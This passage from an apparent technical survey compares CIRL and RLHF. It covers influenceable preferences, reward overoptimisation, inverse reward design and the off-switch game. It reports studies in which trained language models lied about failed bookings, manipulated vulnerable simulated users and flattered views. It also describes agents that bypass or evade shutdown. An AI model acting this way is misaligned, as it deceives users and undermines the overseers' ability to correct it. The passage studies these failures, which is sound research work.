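The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, and the second is what the players earned. The factor $\alpha$ lowers the target. With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, the paper's algorithms drive average regret to zero, which is the 63% guarantee described earlier.

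A fixed pair of policies can still handle changing preferences. The human's policy assigns a signal to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each signal. If the director says "short" on days when she wants a short chapter and "long" on other days, the same pair works for any sequence. The players have to learn a code, but once they share one, she can change her mind without either player relearning anything, because she signals again every round. The assistant in the paper tracks which responses to each signal have earned reward recently, and doesn't keep a belief about $\theta$.

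The 63% comes from having too few signals. If only three different signals are possible, the assistant can give at most three different responses, so the players have to choose three responses that satisfy as many of the possible preferences as they can. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to pick a limited number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. Computer scientists have proved that guaranteeing more than $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the best coverage is NP-hard, and the paper extends that result to assistance games.

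The guarantee depends on the preferences ignoring the players. The paper also considers an opponent who sees the whole history and picks each new preference in response to it. Suppose there are three kinds of report and two signals, and the players score 1 only when the assistant writes the right kind. One of the three kinds must come up in at most a third of the rounds, so a pair of policies that gives up on that kind scores at least two-thirds in hindsight. But the two players choose their policies independently, and the paper proves that the opponent can always find a preference that they will get right at most half the time. They therefore fall short by at least one-sixth of a point per round, however long they play. With $N$ preferences and $N-1$ signals, the shortfall is at least

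$$\frac{N-2}{2N}$$

per round.

This bound compares the players' score with the best pair's full score. With three kinds of report, it doesn't rule out the 63% guarantee, because half is more than 63% of two-thirds. With five or more preferences, it rules the guarantee out, because 63% of four-fifths is slightly more than half.

Real users don't change their minds to defeat their assistants, so the result is little evidence of how badly a typical case would go. But it does show that a guarantee for reactive preferences has to assume something about how people react.

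### When the AI can change what people want

The online game scores each round by the preference the human holds in that round. This is a natural choice when the assistant can't affect her preferences, but when it can, the rule rewards it for making her easier to please.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with dynamic-reward Markov decision processes. These add the person's reward parameters to the things an action can change. The transition rule becomes

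$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),$$

so an action affects both the next state of the world and the next $\theta$. They read $\theta$ broadly, as anything in the person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs and emotions.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to normal. In his normal state he rates being shown such content at −100. As a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time of each action, and that doing nothing is worth 0 to him in his normal state. Showing him conspiracies for $H$ steps then earns

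$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

Over two steps this comes to zero, and over three or more the system should convert him. This is true even if its estimate of his preferences is correct.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences solves the problem if he starts out normal, because the system then leaves him alone. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him the content, and if he recovers by chance, it pushes him back against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They add that retraining may not fix it, because a person the system has kept in one state will express the same preference in the next round of feedback. This matters for iterated RLHF because the people giving new judgements may have been using the previous version for months.

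Scoring an assistant by a person's initial preferences can even lead it to drive the person away from those preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. By his initial preferences, the assistant should get him writing and keep him at it, although he is unhappy at every step afterwards.

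Limiting how far ahead the system plans helps only in some cases. The benefit of Bob's conversion begins at the third step, so a system that plans two steps ahead has no incentive to attempt it. But clickbait gains a click now and reduces trust later, so a system will choose it if it plans one step ahead but not if it plans further.

CIRL can have the same problem once its designer lets $\theta$ change. Suppose the director wants a long report. The assistant's long chapters are worth 6 each to someone who wants long chapters, and its short chapters are worth 10 each to someone who wants short ones. The assistant could spend one chapter's worth of time, earning nothing, persuading her to want a short report. With six chapters left, writing long chapters earns 36, while persuading her first and then writing short ones earns 50. Persuasion earns more whenever at least three chapters remain.

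An agent with a static $\theta$ would never form this plan, because its model has no way to change her preferences. Its drafts might still change them by accident, and it would then take her new taste as evidence of what she had wanted from the start.

### Eight ways to decide which preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement they use. They define a policy as influencing someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

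| Objective | Which preferences judge the outcome | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each step | It rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | It ignores all earlier objections, so manipulation can pay even over one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person holds at the start | It risks lock-in and can leave the person unhappy throughout |
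| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | It doesn't credit the AI for helping the person improve on them, and some influence remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each step, with influence forbidden | It often leaves inaction as the only permitted policy |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | It still permits clickbait, and the system is less capable |
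| Privileged reward | One set that the designer declares correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | It often permits nothing but inaction |

The last objective is their own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means the AI may influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as well off as without the AI. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that no other policy improves on for every version. In the conspiracy example, Bob's two selves disagree so completely that only doing nothing passes.

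Standard RLHF for language models is closest to final reward in this scheme, because raters judge a reply after reading it, and the reply may have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues also list it as myopic, because training usually considers only one reply at a time. Training against a frozen reward model over long conversations is closer to initial reward. Son and colleagues describe NS-DPO as partly initial and partly privileged, because it prioritizes the latest preferences in the data, but users' preferences may have changed by the time they use the model.

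Carroll and colleagues' examples are tiny and use hand-picked numbers, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. The analysis assumes that the AI knows every $\theta$ and how each one changes. This makes the result harder to dismiss, because better inference wouldn't remove the conflict between Bob's preferences before and after they change.

The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If the example used piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers would be the same, but many people would thank a teacher for the change. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that changing the story while keeping the model the same can reverse one's verdict. Neither CIRL nor RLHF contains the information needed to decide whether the influence is good.

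### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which already had safety training, and used another language model to play the users and supply the ratings. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model, kept the ones that users rated especially well or badly, and trained the model on those ratings. They repeated this cycle, much as a developer might keep retraining a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

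Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In one, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users rated the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

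The researchers then made most of the therapy users respond sensibly. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Two attempted fixes worked poorly. Mixing safety data into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to catch.

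The users were all simulated, and the researchers admit that some of them were unrealistic. For example, in the setting where users considered doing something harmful for the first time, those who went ahead always had a good experience. A milder version of the problem appeared with real users in the GPT-4o episode. The experiments show that this kind of training can find and exploit a small group of vulnerable users if one exists, but not how large that group is in practice.

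They are also mostly evidence about gaming feedback, which differs from changing preferences. The user with the failed booking wanted a ticket both before and after the lie, which corrupted only the evidence about his preference. The users who took up a harmful habit after one-sided advice are closer to being influenced in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

An assistance agent has less incentive to game feedback because its reward depends on $\theta$. A lie that earns a thumbs-up gains it nothing if the user has no ticket. But a developer can train directly on $\theta$ only when the human is simulated, as in the Minecraft experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues. With real users, nobody observes $\theta$, so the developer has to compute any score from what people say or do.

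One-shot RLHF has a different protection, which is that the model in training usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply. Williams and colleagues point out that it can therefore learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a model trained on its own users' reactions can learn which tricks work on which users. An assistant that learns about one person in detail over six weeks has the same kind of information, and its objective determines whether it uses that information to help her or to change her.

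## What each does in situations no human has judged

Even when the user's preferences stay fixed, an assistant can go wrong if its work leads to a situation that no earlier judgement covers. Both one-shot RLHF and CIRL must then rely on something other than human input.

### Why comparisons leave some questions open

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features, such as its length, its use of jargon and whether it quotes confidential files. Write $\phi_k(y)$ for the amount of feature $k$ in reply $y$, and $w_k$ for the weight on that feature. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

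$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\big[\phi_k(y_1)-\phi_k(y_2)\big]\Big).$$

If no rater ever saw a reply that quoted confidential files, the difference between the two replies on that feature is zero in every pair, so its weight doesn't affect the fit. A weight of −50 fits the data exactly as well as a weight of 0, and a million more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. The same is true if both replies in every pair quoted the files equally.

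If a feature never varied between the replies that raters compared, the fitting procedure still has to give it a weight. That weight is 0 if the developer penalises large weights. A neural network has no separate weight for each feature, so its score for a reply with an untested feature depends on its starting weights and on how closely the reply resembles others that raters judged. A Bayesian agent's belief about the feature's weight stays at its prior, unless the prior links it to features that did vary. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simple model in which every possible reply has its own independent reward. In that model, the estimated reward of a reply that appears in no comparison stays at its prior mean, however much data the developer collects about other replies.

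The assistant writing the charity report can illustrate a chapter with published statistics, a safe option worth 1 to the director. It can also quote clients' stories from the case files, which would make the chapter livelier and worth 2. No rater has ever judged a reply that quoted case files. There is a 0.1 probability that the director would consider this a serious breach of trust, a loss to her of 50.

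An estimate that sets the unknown cost to zero puts the shortcut at 2, so the assistant takes it. The shortcut's true expected value is

$$0.9\times 2 + 0.1\times(2-50) = -3.$$

An agent that correctly assigns a probability of 0.1 to the director minding if it quotes the files uses the statistics instead, for a reward of 1. It does better if it can ask her first, even though asking reduces its reward by 0.5. Nine times in ten she doesn't mind and it quotes the files for a reward of 2, and otherwise it uses the statistics. Its expected reward is therefore $0.9\times 2 + 0.1\times 1 - 0.5 = 1.4$.

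A reward model that subtracted 5 points, the average loss, from the shortcut's score would also choose the safe route, so that choice doesn't require a full belief. A full belief adds the extra 0.4 only because the director can still answer.

A CIRL agent can fail here too. If its prior rules out any cost for quoting the files, it takes the shortcut without asking, for an expected −3. Her complaint afterwards wouldn't correct it, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. An agent that understates the probability of a cost at 0.5% also takes the shortcut, because it values the shortcut at 1.75 and asking at about 1.5. In this example, asking is the best choice only for an agent that puts the probability between about 1% and 50%.

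### Overoptimisation

An assistant in use may by chance come across a feature no human has judged. RL training makes this much more likely, because it pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including replies it scores highly by mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Training against a flawed reward model often improves replies at first and then makes them worse, which researchers call reward overoptimisation.

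The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. They then scored each policy with the gold model, whose scores they treated as the truth.

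The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For policies trained with RL, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks where $\ln d = a/b - 1$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls back to its starting value at about 148.

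Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with best-of-$n$ sampling, where the system writes $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose a formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and its predictions then matched the results up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to policies leaving the range of replies on which the reward model trained. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward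 on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall.

In these experiments, the KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell expects more capable systems to be better at exploiting gaps between a stated goal and the intended one. Gao and colleagues saw little sign of this when they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gold scores for both peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. But they tested only two sizes, and they warn that a system capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model could break the pattern. Their setup also excludes labeling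 errors, such as a rater choosing a reply that only looks correct.

Newer methods still have this problem. DPO trains no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula relates distance to win rates for DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length didn't prevent win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

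*Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds the same pattern when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each answer. In one run, a model trained on medical questions was tested on a different medical benchmark. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

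A gold score can also rise while a specific failure becomes more common. *CriticHack* (2026) reports this pattern for task success in robot policies trained on rewards from pretrained vision-language models, which judge images against written instructions. Likewise, an overall quality score for the charity report could improve while more chapters quoted confidential files.

Aouad and colleagues examine how much further training the available comparisons can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, with up to 4 billion, learned from as many as 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the true gain grew roughly in proportion to

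$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\,K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, moving the policy further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. More comparisons raise the ceiling slowly. On this formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by about 11%.

Fresh judgements of the latest policy's replies help more directly, because they cover the kinds of replies it now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total distance over $k$ rounds of labelling adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final score, if $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, but it also limited how far the policy could improve.

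### Adding uncertainty to RLHF

A reward model that reported its own uncertainty could warn the policy away from unfamiliar replies. The simplest version is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. The developer can use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are limits or approximations of a single formula:

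$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

The formula averages over the reward model's uncertainty about $r$. In this treatment, $\beta$ is also the KL coefficient from RLHF. A large $\beta$ gives the ordinary average, and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

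Suppose that a breach of trust would reduce the charity director's reward by only 5. Nine of ten reward models don't penalise the shortcut and score it 2, and the tenth scores it −3. The average is 1.5, higher than the safe route's 1. With $\beta = 10$ the adjusted score is about 1.37, so the policy still favours the shortcut, but with $\beta = 1$ it is about −0.76 and the policy favours the safe route. If the one-in-ten split reflects the real odds, choosing the safe route gives up 0.5 on average. The variance-penalty approximation can also be badly wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives −11, although no model scored the shortcut below −3.

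A more basic weakness of ensembles is that all ten models may score the shortcut at 2 if they start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons. No formula based on disagreement can then detect the risk. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensemble members can share failures in this way. When members do disagree about a feature that no comparison covers, the disagreement may come from their different random starting points, which have nothing to do with how likely the director is to object. Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. With five members, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

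Bayesian reward models replace the ensemble with a probability distribution over the network's weights, often only those in the last layer. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this from a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply. The spread mostly captures disagreement among people, while uncertainty about the weights captures what the model hasn't learned. A policy needs the second kind to recognise a situation no one has judged. For example, raters may argue about jargon for years, which shows the developer how they disagree, while nobody has considered the case files. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors in these estimates can grow when a system acts on them, and that the more rigorous methods often need too much computation for wide use.

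A pessimistic objective makes the policy avoid uncertain replies, but it doesn't show whether those replies are good. The developer needs new judgements to learn that. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement, with mixed results. Hahami and colleagues mention a newer method that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model. This costs less than hiring people, but the stronger model may misjudge the same cases. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* lets the reward model adapt to the policy's internal states during training, which keeps it current with the policy but doesn't add new human judgements.

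These remedies recover much of what CIRL offers. A well-calibrated Bayesian reward model lets the policy earn 1 in the original shortcut example, and asking for labels in uncertain cases resembles the CIRL agent's question. But the raters answer on behalf of everyone, and their answers take effect only in the next version of the assistant. The assistant can earn 1.4 only if it asks this director before writing her chapter.

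### Inverse reward design

A developer may suspect that an existing reward function, whether hand-written or learned, leaves something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating the function as evidence about what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind.

In one example, an engineer called Alice expects her robot to cross grass and dirt on its way to a target. She writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

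Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that Alice chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights she specified and $w^*$ for the weights that capture what she really wants. The probability that she would specify $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \tilde w,\tilde M\big]\Big).$$

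Here $\xi$ is a path that the robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$, $\phi(\xi)$ adds up the features along that path, and $\lambda$ reflects how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to form a belief about $w^*$. Since the training environment contains no lava, a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there. Alice is equally likely to choose $\tilde w$ either way, so the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior.

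The same reasoning applies to features that always appeared together. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every type of terrain during training, but in the new environment one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Alice's reward could have relied on either sensor. The robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors read as the target.

The right belief still doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids lava. Suppose an unknown terrain is worth +50 with probability 0.1, −50 with probability 0.1, and otherwise 0. Its average value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward and can't ask about the terrain will choose a shortcut across it that is otherwise worth 2, rather than a safe route worth 1. If the robot could give up 0.5 of reward to learn the terrain's value first, its expected reward would rise from 2 to 6.4. Hadfield-Menell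 and colleagues had their robot, which couldn't ask, plan for the worst of several reward functions sampled from its belief.

Planning for the worst case raises a technical problem because a reward's zero point is arbitrary, and shifting it can change which option looks worst. In one set of tests, comparing each option with the average features seen in training worked best. A developer who takes the lowest score from an ensemble of RLHF reward models faces the same problem, since each model has its own arbitrary zero.

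In the grid-world experiments, 5% of the test terrain was lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered it much less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had provided no lava detector and the robot saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. All methods did worse when the robot first had to classify each square as grass, dirt or target. The robot that took the reward literally was misled when lava was classified as "target". Inverse reward design did worse because it is harder to infer Alice's wishes from terrain that has already been classified.

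These environments were small and had linear rewards. Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions would work better. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot could describe terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of those colours would capture what Alice wants.

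### The off-switch game

When an assistant has misjudged an unfamiliar situation, the last protection is that someone can stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has a reason to allow this. The robot can act at once, which is worth $U$ to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it.

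Let $\pi^H(U)$ be the probability that she lets the robot proceed. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

The first term is the value of leaving the decision to the human, and the second is the best the robot can do by itself. If she is rational, she stops exactly the actions that would harm her, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

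The shortcut example shows how this depends on the robot's belief and the human's reliability. The shortcut is worth 2, or −48 if the hidden cost is real. Suppose a less reliable human makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whichever decision is right.

| Robot's probability that the cost is real | Act at once | Wait for a rational human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
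| 10% | −3 | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| 1% | 1.50 | 1.98 | 1.73 |
| 0.1% | 1.95 | 1.998 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.80 |

With a rational human, the robot always has at least as much reason to wait as to act, but the advantage of waiting shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes certain. With the less reliable human, the robot prefers to bypass her once it thinks the probability of the cost is below about 0.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot completely certain of $U$ has a reason to avoid waiting unless the human is perfectly rational.

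For a normally distributed belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they also derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\Big] - |\mu|\,\Pr(\text{she overrides the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's value. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were random.

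One objection is that the agent defers less as it grows more certain of what a person wants, so an assistant that has worked with someone for months could become the hardest to correct. One reply is that an agent with good evidence should sometimes overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. This defence depends on the agent's confidence being justified.

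A designer who keeps the robot permanently uncertain makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait and less able to choose a good plan to propose, and the loss grew with the number of possible actions.

In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of further information. If the robot could learn about $U$ elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. In a later version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a signal about her preferences. When she is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, but the paper doesn't claim that uncertainty is enough.

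### When the model itself is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more serious objection. In its examples, the agent has the right prior over $\theta$, but the programmers may have made a mistake in the reward function that uses it. One action is worth 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1, and both values of $\theta$ are equally likely. A safe alternative is worth 1. In one game in ten, a sign error makes the agent believe the −50 is +54.

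The faulty agent prefers the dangerous action for either value of $\theta$, so nothing the human says about $\theta$ can change its choice. The fault coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if all other games earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. An off switch doesn't help, because the agent treats the order to stop as information about $\theta$ and rates stopping as worse for either value. The agent has no uncertainty about the part it gets wrong, as with the case-file cost that the prior excluded.

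Carey then tries several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey the switch, the human can earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and then a shutdown if the agent disobeys. But if a route avoids the place where the switch works, the faulty agent takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes a sound agent shut itself down too. A shutdown reward equal to what the agent would have earned otherwise works if avoiding the switch brings a small loss, but fails if it brings even a small gain.

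These games don't contradict the off-switch theorems, which assume that the agent's belief is correct. *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a 2017 paper by Milli and colleagues, proposes a test of that assumption. The agent follows the human's orders for a fixed number of steps and checks whether its model would have predicted them. If the model did badly, the agent keeps obeying from then on. Carey replies that a faulty agent can pass this test. Suppose it records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial, then picks the bad action every time afterwards.

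*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) interprets Carey's result as a warning that an agent may resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is not appropriately specified. This is a fair reading, but specifying the uncertainty appropriately is hard, since a programmer who knew where the mistake was would have fixed it. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The agent would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey considers this quite feasible within CIRL, so the objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

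An agent can also resist correction without any programming error. In the block-building example, the robot assumed the human was an expert, and she couldn't get the shape she wanted. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that the same limit on inferring her goal appears whenever every action that is best for her true goal is also best for a rival goal.

One-shot RLHF provides no incentive of this kind. An agent that planned directly on a single reward estimate would be in the table's bottom row and bypass anyone it considered fallible. A chatbot, however, doesn't consult its reward model after training, so whether it stops when told depends on what training rewarded. If no rater ever judged a refusal to stop, the reward model's score for one is a guess.

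### Hand-built preferences and pretrained knowledge

The CIRL agent has an advantage in the shortcut example only if someone included the cost in the set of possible $\theta$. A designer can list the terrain types for a robot on a grid, but the list for a six-week writing project would have to cover confidentiality, copyright, the trustees' rivalries and many other things that nobody thinks of until they cause problems.

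An RLHF reward model normally starts as a pretrained language model, whose training text includes a great deal about what people object to. It might therefore give a low score to quoting a client's file even though no comparison involved one. The penalty wouldn't need to be accurate, because taking slightly more than 1 point off the shortcut would make the policy choose the safe route. A CIRL agent with no such penalty in its $\theta$ would take the shortcut, however carefully it reasoned.

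There is some evidence that larger reward models generalise better. With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, Gao and colleagues found that the coefficient $b$, which drives the decline in true score, fell smoothly as the reward model grew. That could reflect knowledge from pretraining, although the "true" score also came from a reward model in the same family. However, *CriticHack* builds its tasks around the positions and colours of objects, where vision-language models have documented weaknesses, and finds failures that grow during training. A single score doesn't show whether it resulted from a pretrained model's knowledge or its blind spots.

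Assistance agents can use the same knowledge. Systems such as GOOD already use a language model to generate possible goals, so the designer doesn't have to list them all. The agent can then ask the director about something that neither she nor its designer had mentioned. But if none of the generated goals includes protecting her clients' privacy, the assistant will quote the files without asking.

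## What each assumes about the person

Even if an assistant's list of possible preferences includes the right one, it must still infer from the person's behaviour which one she holds. This inference requires a human model, and the models used in CIRL and RLHF usually come from the same family.

### Noisily rational choice

The usual assumption is that people tend to choose what is better for them but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Let $Q(a;\theta)$ be the total reward that someone with preferences $\theta$ can expect after action $a$. The probability that she takes the action is then

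$$P(a\mid\theta) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q(a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda Q(a';\theta)}}.$$

Researchers call this noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, choice. The number $\lambda$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\lambda = 0$ she chooses at random, and when $\lambda$ is large she almost always takes the best action.

With only two options, the formula simplifies to

$$P(a_1\mid\theta) = \sigma\big(\lambda\,[Q(a_1;\theta) - Q(a_2;\theta)]\big).$$

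With $\lambda = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. RLHF rarely needs a separate $\lambda$ because the reward model can learn rewards that already include that factor. Doubling $\lambda$ and halving every reward, for example, leaves the probabilities unchanged.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same idea to demonstrations, pushing a robot away and switching it off, as well as to comparisons. It interprets all of them as choices, which people often make without meaning to send a message.

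CIRL requires predicting more of a person's behaviour than RLHF does. An RLHF reward model has to predict which of two finished replies a rater will pick. The developer supplies both replies, so there is no need to guess what other options the rater considered. A CIRL agent has to predict which of hundreds of possible edits the charity director will make, whether she will answer a question, and how she will react to each draft. In the full game, it also has to predict how her behaviour depends on what she thinks the agent believes.

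The designer's list of the director's options is also an assumption about her. If she is indifferent between keeping a paragraph and removing it, the formula gives a 50% chance that she removes it. If the designer counts "delete" and "cut" as separate actions, the chance rises to 67%, although nothing about her has changed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* avoids this problem in its block-building game by treating placements that produce equivalent shapes as one action, but a writing task has no comparably clear list of actions.

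The designer can't learn the human model from behaviour alone either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that a system can't learn both a person's values and how she acts on them without further assumptions. If the director keeps deleting technical paragraphs, she may want a short report and choose well, or want a long one and reliably choose badly. Her deletions fit both explanations equally well. Likewise, a rater's comparisons fit just as well if every reward is reversed and $\lambda$ is made negative. Lang and colleagues say that noisy rationality is false in practice, but they use it because they expect real people to cause problems at least as bad as the ones they derive from it.

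### How rational the AI should expect people to be

In the grid-navigation experiment of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's regret was lowest when it assumed an intermediate $\lambda$. A simple example shows why both extremes lose information. Suppose one person values a short report 1 unit more than a long one, and another values it 3 units more. Here is how often each would choose the short report under different assumptions:

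| Assumed $\lambda$ | Prefers short by 1 | Prefers short by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% | almost 100% |

A robot that assumes $\lambda = 0$ treats choices as unrelated to preferences, so it never updates its belief. If it assumes $\lambda = 10$, it expects both people to behave almost identically, so it can learn that someone prefers short reports but not how strongly. That matters if a longer report could include something worth 2 units, because one of these people would accept the extra length and the other wouldn't. If it assumes $\lambda = 1$, it can tell them apart by how often they choose the long report.

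A high $\lambda$ also makes the robot overreact to slips. Suppose it is deciding whether someone prefers the short report by 3 units or the long one by 3. A single choice multiplies the odds by $e^{3\lambda}$, which is about 20 at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 10$ the factor is about ten trillion, so one careless click would settle the matter.

The demonstrator on the grid was an algorithm, so the experiment shows which assumption about the demonstrator's rationality makes a robot easiest to teach, not how rational real people are.

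### When the robot expects a teacher

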